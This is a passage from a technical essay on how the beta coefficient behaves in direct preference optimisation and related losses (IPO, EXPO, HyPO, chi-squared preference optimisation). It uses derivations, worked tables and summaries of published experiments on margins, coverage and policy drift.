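The label-smoothed loss equals the expected DPO loss for a pair whose chosen response is preferred with probability $1-\epsilon$, so its minimum lies at a margin of $\text{logit}(1-\epsilon)/\beta$. A smoothing rate of 0.1 gives every pair the optimum of a 9 to 1 split, and a rate of 0.01 roughly doubles the margin at the same beta. The optimum is finite because the developer assumes a nonzero $\epsilon$. With one label per pair, there are no repeated judgements from which to estimate $\epsilon$, and many combinations of $\epsilon$ and beta give the same target margin.

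When a pair does have several labels, the three losses weigh agreement differently. The optimal margins at a beta of 0.1 are:

| Share of labels for the preferred response | DPO | DPO with smoothing of 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 15.2 | 4 |
| 100%, including any single label | infinite | 22.0 | 5 |

Halving beta doubles every finite entry, but beta's units differ between columns. Beta is the penalty per unit of drift, measured in units of label noise for DPO and in win rate for IPO. In IPO, a beta of 0.1 therefore penalises each unit of drift as much as a loss of ten percentage points in win rate. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO and keeps beta at 0.1 is asking for a much smaller change to the policy, with about a quarter of the margin even for pairs on which annotators barely agree.

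In IPO, beta sets a finite target for the margin, but it can also change the scale of the updates, depending on how the loss is implemented. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the loss as $(\beta\Delta-\tfrac12)^2$, which has the same minimum as the loss above but equals it multiplied by $\beta^2$. Azar and colleagues' algorithm multiplies the loss above by beta instead. At the start of training, where the margin is zero, halving beta therefore doubles the gradient with no multiplier, leaves it unchanged in Azar and colleagues' version and halves it in the survey's.

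A finite target also limits which misordered pairs training can correct. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$, IPO can reach zero loss with the pair still in the wrong order. At a beta of 0.1, training corrects only gaps smaller than 5. Reversing a gap of 47, the standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' data, would require a beta of about 0.01. The target also constrains only the relative probability of the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO keeps their ratio near the reference ratio without keeping the policy itself near the reference.

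### What a trade-off coefficient should do at its extremes

Hu and co-workers turned the complaint about single labels into a general test in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025). If a coefficient trades closeness to the reference policy against agreement with the preferences, its largest values should give the reference policy and its smallest values should give a policy that reflects only the preferences. Between these extremes, the policy should change smoothly as the coefficient changes.

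The strong interpolation criterion requires the policy at the low end of beta's range to match the annotators' preferences in proportion. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, the policy should produce A three times as often as B. The weak criterion requires only that the policy at the low end put all its probability on the best response. DPO meets only the weak criterion, and only when every preference lies strictly between 0 and 1. With one label per pair it meets neither, because the policy that minimises its loss no longer depends on the reference at any finite beta. IPO still meets the weak criterion with such labels. No loss in a broad family built on comparisons with the reference, which includes DPO and IPO, can meet the strong criterion.

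The importance of this failure depends on the application, as Hu and colleagues say. A developer who wants the single best answer has little reason to mind that a low beta favours it exclusively. A developer who wants varied answers has more reason to want the strong criterion, particularly where annotators disagree because their tastes differ.

They also prove that a loss in this family cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference is already ideal. For example, suppose a prompt has two responses, and the better one is preferred 75% of the time but has a probability of only 10% under the reference. With beta at one third, DPO's exact optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by 27, which raises its probability to 75% and matches the preference. On another prompt with the same preference, the reference probability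 may already be 75%. The same beta multiplies those odds by 27 too, and the probability overshoots to about 99%.

Hu and colleagues' alternative, explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), measures preferences on the policy itself and puts closeness to the reference in a separate term. One version minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)+\kappa\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

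averaged over the data. The first term is the DPO loss with beta fixed at one and the reference removed. The second is an explicit penalty with weight $\kappa$ (kappa), which Hu and colleagues call lambda. Its KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from drift as defined for RLHF, averaging over the reference's responses instead of the trained policy's, so training needs no fresh samples from the policy. The penalty grows without limit as any response that the reference can produce approaches zero probability. For a single label and an even two-way reference, the optimal probability of the preferred response is $(1+\kappa/2)/(1+\kappa)$, or 98% at a $\kappa$ of 0.05 and 75% at a $\kappa$ of 1.

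The second version uses a squared loss. Its target for the policy's probability of choosing $y_w$ over $y_l$ is a weighted average of the reference's probability, with weight $\kappa$, and the recorded label, with weight $1-\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is 0.2, the target is 90% if the reference gives $y_w$ a 50% probability and 82% if it gives $y_w$ 10%. The preferred response should therefore end up more likely than the other even when the reference ranked them badly. In practice, such pairs may hardly move. With a reference gap of −47, the policy's probability of choosing $y_w$ is near $10^{-21}$, and the squared loss is almost flat there unless the code rescales the log-probabilities, for example by length.

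EXPO cannot recover information that the labels lack. The proof that it meets the strong criterion assumes labels drawn at their true frequencies. With one label for an isolated pair, the policy converges to the recorded choice as $\kappa$ goes to zero, as in IPO. EXPO does restore control at the reference end of the range, where DPO's coefficient stops working with single labels.

Hu and colleagues' synthetic experiments match the theory. They set the ideal probabilities of three responses to 60%, 30% and 10%, started from a reference of 40%, 40% and 20%, and drew labels at the corresponding frequencies. With a coefficient of 0.00001, EXPO reached the ideal policy, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first response. With a coefficient of 100, every method stayed at the reference. In a second test with two prompts, only EXPO improved the policy on the prompt where the reference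 was poor while preserving it on the prompt where the reference was already good.

The results on language models are less decisive. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.3% with the squared version of EXPO, 16.7% with DPO and 13.3% with IPO. Without the correction, EXPO and DPO tied at 14.6% and IPO had 11.2%. IPO did worse than DPO on both measures, even though only IPO has a well-behaved optimum when each pair is labelled once. That is hard to explain if the distant optimum governs what training produces. On the Anthropic data, Hu and colleagues gave DPO and IPO the same coefficient, 0.1, and reported that both versions of EXPO won more often than either. But a coefficient of 0.1 sets a target of 5 in IPO and no target in DPO, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of a finite optimum.

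### Why real margins stay finite

Real runs do not drive every rejected response to zero probability. The published DPO models that Chen and colleagues examined still ranked the rejected response above the preferred one in most pairs. The argument about single labels is correct about the loss, so something other than the loss on an isolated pair must be keeping the margins down.

Sharing parameters across pairs does not by itself make the optimum finite. A step that raises the margin on one pair changes the margin on others, so the policy cannot treat each pair as a separate problem. But if some direction in parameter space raises every margin at once, the loss keeps falling along that direction, as it does in logistic regression. A model with billions of parameters, trained on tens of thousands of pairs, probably has such directions.

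Sharing produces a finite optimum when the labels conflict. For example, ten prompts might be so similar that the model must give the same margin to the shorter answer on all of them, while annotators chose the shorter answer on only nine. Although each pair has one label, the loss on the group is the same as for a single pair with a 9 to 1 split, and the optimum is again $2.197/\beta$. For any preference that the model can learn only as a general tendency, beta works as the constraint reading describes, with the frequency across similar pairs in place of agreement among annotators. This seems the best defence of the constraint reading for single-label data. However, prompts differ, and a large model with enough training can memorise the exception and fit all ten labels.

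Labels can also conflict within one prompt. If annotators choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each pair has a single label, yet DPO's optimum is finite and equals the reference. In general, the optimum is finite only if the responses cannot be split into two groups such that one group wins every recorded comparison with the other. With two responses and one label, such a split always exists, so the optimum is not finite.

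Early stopping keeps margins finite whether or not the labels conflict. Azar and colleagues acknowledge it as a remedy, and their own experiments, which did without it, took 18,000 steps to train only three parameters. When Hu and colleagues ran DPO on the Anthropic data, they made a single pass over it at a learning rate of one millionth. Such a run ends while the loss on many pairs is still falling.

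The effect of beta then depends on the stopping rule. If a developer stops when the loss on a pair reaches 0.01, beta times the margin is 4.6, so the margin is 46 at a beta of 0.1 and 9.2 at a beta of 0.5. A smaller beta still gives a larger margin, as the constraint reading predicts. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the margin depends on how fast it grew, and a smaller beta makes the early gradient smaller.

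Hu and colleagues accept that DPO policies still reflect the reference in practice, and more so as beta rises. They attribute this to implicit constraints and cite Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, for details. That paper argues that the link between DPO and RLHF may be obscured once training includes the constraints that are inevitable in practice. *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, states more strongly that the derivation "no longer holds" under such constraints.

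Hu and colleagues (2024) explain that the derivation of DPO assumes the policy can take any shape, but a real run can reach only some policies. Limits on model capacity, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and early stopping all restrict the set. For a single epoch at a fixed learning rate, the set contains only the policies reachable in that number of updates. Hu and colleagues prove that the best policy within such a set can differ between DPO and RLHF, even with the true reward and the same coefficient. They also trained small three-response policies with both objectives at a beta of 0.1, adding the same penalty, similar to weight decay, to each. Without the penalty the two policies agreed, and as its weight increased they moved further apart. The experiment is tiny and doesn't show which policy is better, but it contradicts the assumption that an extra constraint leaves the meaning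 of beta unchanged.

They also rewrite the DPO loss in a way that helps to locate the reference's influence. Apart from a constant, the loss on a pair equals

$$\log\left(\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]^{\beta}+\left[\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right]^{\beta}\right)$$

Only the second ratio changes during training. When a pair has only one label, the loss falls until that ratio is zero, whatever the first ratio is. The reference and beta determine where the loss curve begins to flatten, and therefore how strongly a pair still affects the parameters at each stage of training. Kong and colleagues build on a similar idea to derive DPO from a simple Gaussian model, without using RLHF.

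When each pair is labelled only once, beta affects the trained model more by changing the path of training than by setting the location of a minimum. Conflicts among similar pairs may restore some of the minimum's influence, but none of these experiments measured how much. A beta reported without the learning rate, number of steps and stopping rule therefore gives little information about how far the model moved. Developers who want beta to set a definite target can use IPO or label smoothing, and should then compare the average margin at the end of the run with that target. If IPO at a beta of 0.1 finishes with an average margin of 1 on its training pairs, the margin probably didn't stop growing because of the target of 5, and developers should check the length of the run before adjusting beta.

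## Whether a limit on the training pairs limits the whole policy

IPO and label smoothing give the margin on each training pair a finite target, but drift is an average over the responses the trained policy generates, and these almost never match a training response word for word. The DPO loss depends only on the margins, so it limits the rest of the policy only if the probabilities of other responses change with those of the trained ones. Whether they do depends on coverage, the extent to which the training pairs include the responses the trained policy may produce, and on how the model generalises from those pairs.

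### One pair and a response outside it

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses. The reference gives A and B 49% each and C 2%. Annotators compare only A and B, and choose A 75% of the time. At a beta of 1, the expected loss is lowest when A is three times as likely as B. Every policy with that ratio has the same margin and the same loss, whatever probability it gives to C. If that probability is $q$, the drift is

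$$q\log\frac{q}{0.02}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.98}+0.131\,(1-q)$$

The last term is the drift within the pair, from an even split to 75/25. The other two measure the movement of probability between the pair and C. Each policy in this table minimises the loss exactly at its beta:

| Beta | A | B | C | Margin | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 24.5% | 2% | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 1.10 | 1.34 |
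| 1 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 98% | 1.10 | 3.74 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 98% | 0.22 | 3.74 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.002% | 2% | 10.99 | 0.68 |

A policy trained at a beta of 5 can therefore be further from the reference than one trained at 0.1, even when both minimise their loss. RLHF would rule out most of these policies because its penalty also applies to C.

Training starts at the reference, though, and this strongly affects which minimiser it reaches. Suppose the model keeps a separate adjustable score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. A gradient step on this pair raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. At a beta of 1, the run ends at 73.7% for A, 24.6% for B and 1.7% for C, with a drift of 0.129. The smallest drift of any policy with a 3 to 1 ratio is 0.128, so gradient descent from the reference ends very close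 to the minimiser with the least drift. In a language model, however, responses share parameters instead of having separate scores, so a step that favours A over B also changes the probability of responses that nobody compared.

### Why both responses in a pair can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, cite three groups that observed this, and attribute it to generalisation. In their example, two features describe each response: response 1 has features (1, 0), response 2 has (½, ½) and response 3 has (0, 1). A response's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the reference gives all three the same probability. Annotators compare only responses 1 and 2. Suppose that the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The weights printed in the paper give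 the rewards in reverse order, which would make response 1 the best and undo the effect.)

To favour response 2 over response 1, the model has to put more weight on the second feature, and this raises response 3 even more. At a beta of 1, an exact fit gives response 1 a probability of 0.01% and response 3, which no pair contains, 98.9%. Response 2, the preferred response, falls from 33% to 1.1%. This is a good outcome if response 3 is the best, as it is here, but the same comparisons would produce the same policy if it were the worst.

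Raising beta to 5 in this example lowers the probability of response 3 to 64% and cuts the drift from 1.04 to 0.22. The shared features tie the unseen response to the margin, so limiting the margin also limits that response. This is the best case for the constraint reading when coverage is poor, because it shows that beta can restrain responses outside the data if their probabilities follow the trained margins in a regular way.

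Song and colleagues ran two simulations to test the role of shared features. The first used 100 responses, 16 features and comparisons among only half of the responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. The second simulation removed the features, so that each of 500 responses had to be learned independently, and again trained on half of them. The average probability of the unseen responses rose, although training had no information about their quality. This is puzzling because plain gradient descent on separate scores, starting from a uniform policy, would make the unseen responses slightly less likely, for the reason given above. The rise presumably comes from the optimiser, the starting policy or the way the code represents probabilities.

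### A squared penalty inside the loss

Near the start of training, the DPO loss does contain something like a penalty on drift. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO, IPO and several other methods as one family of losses, $\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\Delta)]$, with a different function $f$ for each. When the margins are small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\Delta)]\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]+\frac{f''(0)}{2}\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

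and for DPO this becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\log2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

The linear term rewards a larger margin, and the squared term penalises any margin other than zero. Dividing the loss by beta leaves $-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\Delta]+\tfrac{\beta}{8}\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$, where beta sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, much as lambda does in RLHF. In this sense, beta acts as a constraint from the first steps and not just at the optimum. The approximation is good up to a scaled margin of about 1, where it gives a loss of 0.318 and the true value is 0.313. At a scaled margin of 2, the approximate loss on a pair with one label stops falling, but the true loss continues to fall.

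This penalty is an average over the training pairs. Tang and colleagues show that its gradient has the same form as the gradient of the KL divergence, up to a constant factor, when both responses in each pair are fresh samples from the current policy. RLHF and DPO therefore penalise the same kind of change on different responses. In the three-response example, DPO's squared penalty depends on the ratio of A's probability to B's, but not on C's probability.

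Tang and colleagues built a small example in which reducing the squared penalty need not reduce the KL divergence. The reference is a mixture of three bell curves on a line. The trained policy is the same mixture shifted sideways by a distance $c$, and the data come from three narrower curves at randomly chosen places. Both measures are zero when $c$ is zero, but as $c$ moves away from zero, the squared penalty has several local minima, some far from the reference. Gradient descent on the penalty could settle in one of these while the KL divergence stays high. They acknowledge that the example is limited, because the two measures rise and fall together near the reference, where DPO begins.

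Tang and colleagues then measured the penalty and the KL divergence while training language models to summarise, starting from the reference. With a squared loss and a large beta, the penalty stayed low and the KL divergence followed it fairly closely. With a small beta, the penalty grew quickly and the relationship weakened. In the region where the two agreed best, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32. By these figures, both grew about a hundredfold and the KL divergence was about ten times larger throughout, although the paper describes it as varying an order of magnitude more drastically. If the training pairs were typical of what the policy writes, a small KL divergence would be about half the penalty. The much larger value suggests that the policy changed much more on its own responses than the margins on the training pairs would indicate.

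### Comparing beta across losses

The same expansion shows why a beta chosen for one loss may be wrong for another. Near the reference, the strength of the penalty relative to the reward is beta times $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. This ratio of derivatives is ½ for DPO and 1 for the squared loss $(\beta\Delta-1)^2$, so DPO needs about twice the beta for the same relative penalty near the reference. The squared loss is IPO as Tang and colleagues write it, with a target of $1/\beta$ for $\Delta$ instead of $1/(2\beta)$.

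The tail of the loss function matters more when the policy is further from the reference. The exponential loss $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ also has a ratio of 1, yet in their experiments it restrained the policy about as weakly as DPO did. The squared losses restrained it more strongly, apparently because their gradient vanishes or reverses once the margin passes its target.

When Tang and colleagues used a large preference model for both the labels and the final judgements, the squared losses reached their best quality at a beta of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. Every loss reached a similar best quality at a similar KL divergence. When they trained on human labels and used a PaLM 2 model as the judge, nearly all the losses did best with a beta between 0.1 and 1, so the difference between losses may be small compared with the difference between tasks. They conclude that beta needs tuning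 for each loss. Their results also suggest that comparing losses at equal KL divergence is fairer than comparing them at equal beta.

These experiments also support the constraint reading. DPO runs with larger betas had smaller KL divergence during training. At a beta of 0.01 the policy easily drifted far enough to lose quality, and at 100 it stayed too close to the reference to reach the best quality. This ordering held in runs of 20,000 steps that began at the reference, although the loss does not guarantee it.

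### Coverage as a condition for a guarantee

Song and colleagues identify conditions that would turn that tendency into a guarantee. The strongest, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that no policy under consideration gives any response more than $C$ times its reference probability. They assume the training responses are sampled from the reference policy, so $C$ limits how common a response that is rare in the data can become after training. Under this condition, the policy trained with DPO falls short of the best policy by an amount at most proportional to $C$ times the typical error in its implied rewards.

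They prove that there is no guarantee without global coverage. In their counterexample, the reference produces responses 1 and 2 but never response 3. Lowering the log-probabilities of responses 1 and 2 by the same small amount from their optimal values leaves the margin unchanged and the implied rewards nearly right. But the probabilities must sum to one, so the remainder goes to response 3. With a reward error of only 0.01 and a beta of 0.1, response 3 receives 9.5% of the probability. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, because the reference gives response 3 zero probability.

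RLHF needs a weaker condition, because its penalty applies to samples from the policy. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R$ and $R$, the RLHF optimum drifts at most $2R/\lambda$ from the reference, and coverage matters only for policies within that distance. Song and colleagues caution that the coverage constant may be exponentially large even for these policies.

The divergence is infinite only because the reference probability of response 3 is exactly zero. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. If the reference probability of response 3 were $e^{-100}$, moving 9.5% of the policy onto it would produce a large but finite drift of about 9. The proof also shows only that such a policy exists among those that fit the data well. Training might never reach it, and starting at the reference gives some protection, as the example with separate scores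 showed.

### Adding a KL term on the model's own samples

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), puts back the term that DPO removed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\kappa\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At every step, the code computes the DPO loss on a batch of pairs, then samples new responses from the current policy to estimate the gradient of the KL term. This requires no labels for the new responses and no reward model. The penalty in Hu and colleagues' EXPO uses responses from the reference policy instead, so it cannot directly penalise text that only the trained policy tends to write.

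Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models with DPO and HyPO for one pass over TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of summaries. They apparently used a beta of 0.05 for both methods. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the drift was 45 with DPO and 27 with HyPO, and the win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 42% with DPO and 46% with HyPO. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the drift was 69 with DPO and 49 with HyPO, and the win rates were 44% and 51%. HyPO also kept the larger model closer to the reference than DPO did when they extended training to five passes.

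The weight $\kappa$ was only 0.0001, so a drift of 45 adds roughly 0.0045 to a loss that starts at 0.69. This small term still removed 30% to 40% of the drift, which suggests that much of the drift did little to reduce the DPO loss. We would expect this if that part of the drift mostly moved probability onto responses outside the pairs.

The results on general chat are weaker evidence. HyPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 to 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO, but that run also used a length penalty. HyPO took 18 hours on the chat model, against three for DPO, and Song and colleagues say that its summaries still win less often than PPO's.

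### A penalty on the probability ratio

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty would be too weak to prevent overoptimisation even if training enforced it perfectly. In overoptimisation, the policy exploits errors in the learned rewards, mostly on responses that are rare in the data, and its true quality falls. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a rare response 1,000 times more likely adds just 6.9 to the penalty each time the policy produces it.

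Their example, with $n$ training pairs, shows why DPO needs a large beta. A safe response has a reward of ½ and a reference probability of ½. Two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and a reference probability of $1/(2n)$ each. All other responses have a reward of 0. With 1,000 pairs, about one dataset in seven contains neither rare response, so the good one cannot be identified from the data. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for the bad one. Under DPO, the odds of that response relative to the safe one are then $e^{1/(2\beta)}/n$. These odds exceed 1 whenever beta is below $1/(2\log n)$, which is 0.07 for 1,000 pairs.

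Their alternative, chi-squared preference optimisation, adds the ratio itself to the logarithm. Write $\rho=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for each response. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\phi(\rho_w)-\phi(\rho_l)]\big),\qquad \phi(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho$$

with a clip that keeps the expression inside the sigmoid within a fixed range. DPO is the same loss with $\phi(\rho)=\log\rho$. The added term corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between the ratio and 1 over the reference's responses. At the optimum for a given reward, the largest ratio is then of the order of $1+R/\beta$, where $R$ is now the maximum reward. Under a KL penalty it can be of the order of $e^{R/\beta}$. With a maximum reward of 1 and a beta of 0.1, those figures are 11 and 22,000.

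For the illustration with 1,000 pairs and the wrong guess, the two formulas give these policies:

| Beta | DPO: safe response | DPO: wrongly favoured response | Chi-squared: safe response | Chi-squared: wrongly favoured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 87% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.2% | 62% | 0.1% |

At the two smallest betas, DPO also makes every response in the data less likely than it was under the reference, so both responses in a pair lose probability here too. DPO does well at a beta of 0.15, so this example does not show that every beta fails. Huang and colleagues prove that claim with a more elaborate construction. The table does show how narrow the range of useful betas can be for DPO when the learned reward is wrong about something rare.

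The guarantee for chi-squared preference optimisation compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi'$. With a suitable beta, and with high probability, its expected true reward falls short of that of $\pi'$ by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C'\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C'=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\left[\frac{\pi'(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $V$ is a bound on the differences between implied rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The important quantity is $C'$, which measures how well the reference covers the one policy in the comparison. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The result can therefore still be good when the data on strange responses are poor, as long as the data cover some good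 policy. The exponential factor can make the bound very loose in practice, and the best beta depends on $C'$, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO still lacks the same guarantee for general models if it includes a supervised loss on the reference's responses, as several groups have proposed.

One experiment compared chi-squared preference optimisation with DPO on TL;DR, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. At a beta of 0.05, the win rates after one pass over the data were 56.5% for chi-squared preference optimisation and 55.8% for DPO, a difference well within the noise. After four passes they were 48% and 38%. At a beta of 0.005, DPO's win rate was 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while that of chi-squared preference optimisation stayed between 50% and 53%. Chi-squared preference optimisation also had a much lower KL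 divergence at the same beta. However, its added term makes the penalty stronger, so using the same beta for both methods does not make the comparison equal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method tolerates a badly chosen beta than that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned.

### Drift in ordinary training runs

A sceptic could say that most of these failures come from constructions designed to fail. Real runs begin at the reference and take small steps. Tang and colleagues make this point about their own counterexample, and there is a simple reason for it. A small step changes the log-probability of an unseen response $y'$ in proportion to the learning rate times

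$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

A response becomes more likely if the gradient of its log-probability points the same way as the gradient of the margin. Over a short run, halving the learning rate roughly halves the change in log-probability for every response, whether or not it is in the training data. A short run with small steps therefore limits how far the whole policy moves, as well as how much the margins change.

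Small changes can still accumulate over a long response. A change of 0.1 per token in log-probability adds up to 30 over 300 tokens. Song and colleagues' DPO runs used modest settings, with one pass at a learning rate of three millionths, yet the drift reached 45 for the smaller model and 69 for the larger on summaries of at most 53 tokens. That is at least 0.85 and 1.3 per token, respectively. On geometric average, each token in the smaller model's summaries was more than twice as likely under the trained policy as under the reference. The drift was measured on the models' own summaries, so it includes responses outside the training pairs.

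However, a large drift does not prove that the constraint failed. With a lambda of 0.05 and rewards between −2 and 2, the bound for the RLHF optimum is 80, so that policy could also drift by 69. The comparison with HyPO is stronger evidence, because a tiny penalty on the policy's own samples reduced the drift while the win rate rose. Together with Tang and colleagues' measurements, it suggests that ordinary DPO runs drift on unseen responses more than they need to in order to fit the preferences. Larger betas usually reduce that drift, but nobody can calculate by how much from the training pairs.

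A developer who wants to know how far the whole policy has moved therefore has to sample responses from it, because the loss and the average margin don't measure this. Logging the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately also helps, since a fall in both may mean that probability is moving to other responses. But a response with a log-probability of −42 has less than one part in $10^{18}$ of the total probability, so losing all of it frees almost nothing. The fall matters if similar responses lose probability too.

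If the margins are modest and the sampled drift is large, raising beta may help only a little. Fewer passes over the data, a lower learning rate or a KL term on fresh samples would limit the drift more directly. New comparisons between responses from the current model would improve coverage where it has become poor. However, Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove for IPO that some settings make the policy oscillate or collapse onto a few responses over repeated rounds, when the model's outputs supply the next round's pairs and the model becomes part of the next reference. They find similar behaviour for DPO. A developer who collects data in rounds should therefore measure drift from the original model as well as from the latest reference.

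## How beta changes the size of each training step

Under plain gradient descent, a low beta acts like a low learning rate because beta multiplies every step. Both limit how far the whole policy moves, whether or not the training pairs cover the responses it produces. But if beta is read as the strength of a constraint on the policy, a lower beta should let the policy move further. Each prediction holds over part of the range of beta, and the boundary between them depends on the amount of training.

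### The gradient on one pair

The gradient follows from the chain rule, in steps that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out line by line. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scaled margin $u=\beta\Delta$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the derivative of $u$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $\beta$, so

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

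Multiplying this by $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ gives the loss gradient for the model's parameters $\theta$. The factor $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one. The reference policy is fixed during training, so it contributes nothing to $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ and affects the loss gradient only through the value of $\Delta$ inside the sigmoid.

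Beta acts in two places. As the factor in front, it scales the whole gradient. Inside the sigmoid, it determines how large the margin grows before the pair saturates, meaning that it stops contributing much. The sigmoid factor falls to half its starting value when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 1.10. That happens at a margin of 110 when beta is 0.01, 11 when beta is 0.1 and 1.1 when beta is 1. Together, the two factors give these gradient sizes:

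| Margin | Beta = 0.01 | Beta = 0.1 | Beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0048 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.0007 | $2\times10^{-22}$ |

At the start of training, a larger beta always gives a larger gradient. At a margin of 50, a larger beta gives a smaller gradient, except for betas below about 0.026. For any positive margin $\Delta$, the gradient is largest when $\beta\Delta$ is about 1.28, so at a margin of 10 the largest gradient comes from a beta of about 0.13. If the margin is negative, the sigmoid factor rises towards 1 as the margin falls, so the gradient never exceeds beta, however badly the policy has misordered the pair.

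Rafailov and colleagues describe the sigmoid factor as a weight on each example, larger when the policy's implied rewards put the two responses in the wrong order. Beta controls how uneven these weights are. If one pair has a margin of 10 and another has a margin of −10, the second gets 1.1 times the weight of the first at a beta of 0.01, 2.7 times at 0.1 and 22,000 times at 1. Raising beta therefore shifts weight towards the pairs that the policy still gets wrong, which can also change the direction of a batch's gradient. This can't happen at the first step, because every pair still has the same weight.

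Other preference objectives share this structure. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* finds that different objectives have the same local update directions and differ only in the scalar weights on them. Kruzhilov compares the weights and finds that beta multiplies them in SimPO, in KTO (which learns from single responses rated good or bad) and in TDPO, a token-level variant. Beta remains a factor when Gaussian label noise replaces logistic, a change that makes the initial gradient about 1.6 times larger. IPO in its plain squared form is an exception, because its initial gradient grows as beta falls.

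### One pair and a fixed amount of training

With learning rate $\eta$, an SGD step on one pair adds $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta$ to the parameters. The learning rate and the front factor appear only as a product. Halving beta and doubling the learning rate therefore leaves the first step exactly as it was, and later steps differ only because the sigmoid saturates at a different margin. (The Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients, cancels much of the front factor.)

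A simple model shows how the two effects of beta combine over a run. The step changes the margin by its inner product with $\nabla_\theta\Delta$, which is $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,g^2$, where $g$ is the length of $\nabla_\theta\Delta$. Suppose that $g$ stays constant and the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, an approximation known as gradient flow. Then

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=\eta g^2\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad (1+e^u)\,du=\eta g^2\beta^2\,dt$$

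and integrating from the start of training gives

$$u+e^u-1=c\,\beta^2,\qquad c=\eta g^2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Beta enters squared because it scales the gradient and then also converts the margin into $u$. The constant $c$ measures the amount of training. It doubles if either the learning rate or the number of steps doubles.

The next table applies this equation with $c=10{,}000$. The figures are calculated for an idealised pair, not measured or taken from a published paper. The middle column repeats the calculation with the expected gradient for a pair whose labels split 75 to 25, and the last column gives the exact optimum for that pair, $\text{logit}(0.75)/\beta$.

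| Beta | Margin reached, all labels agree | Margin reached, labels split 75/25 | Exact optimum for the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 2.5 | 1,099 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 22 | 110 |
| 0.029 | 69 | 31 | 38 |
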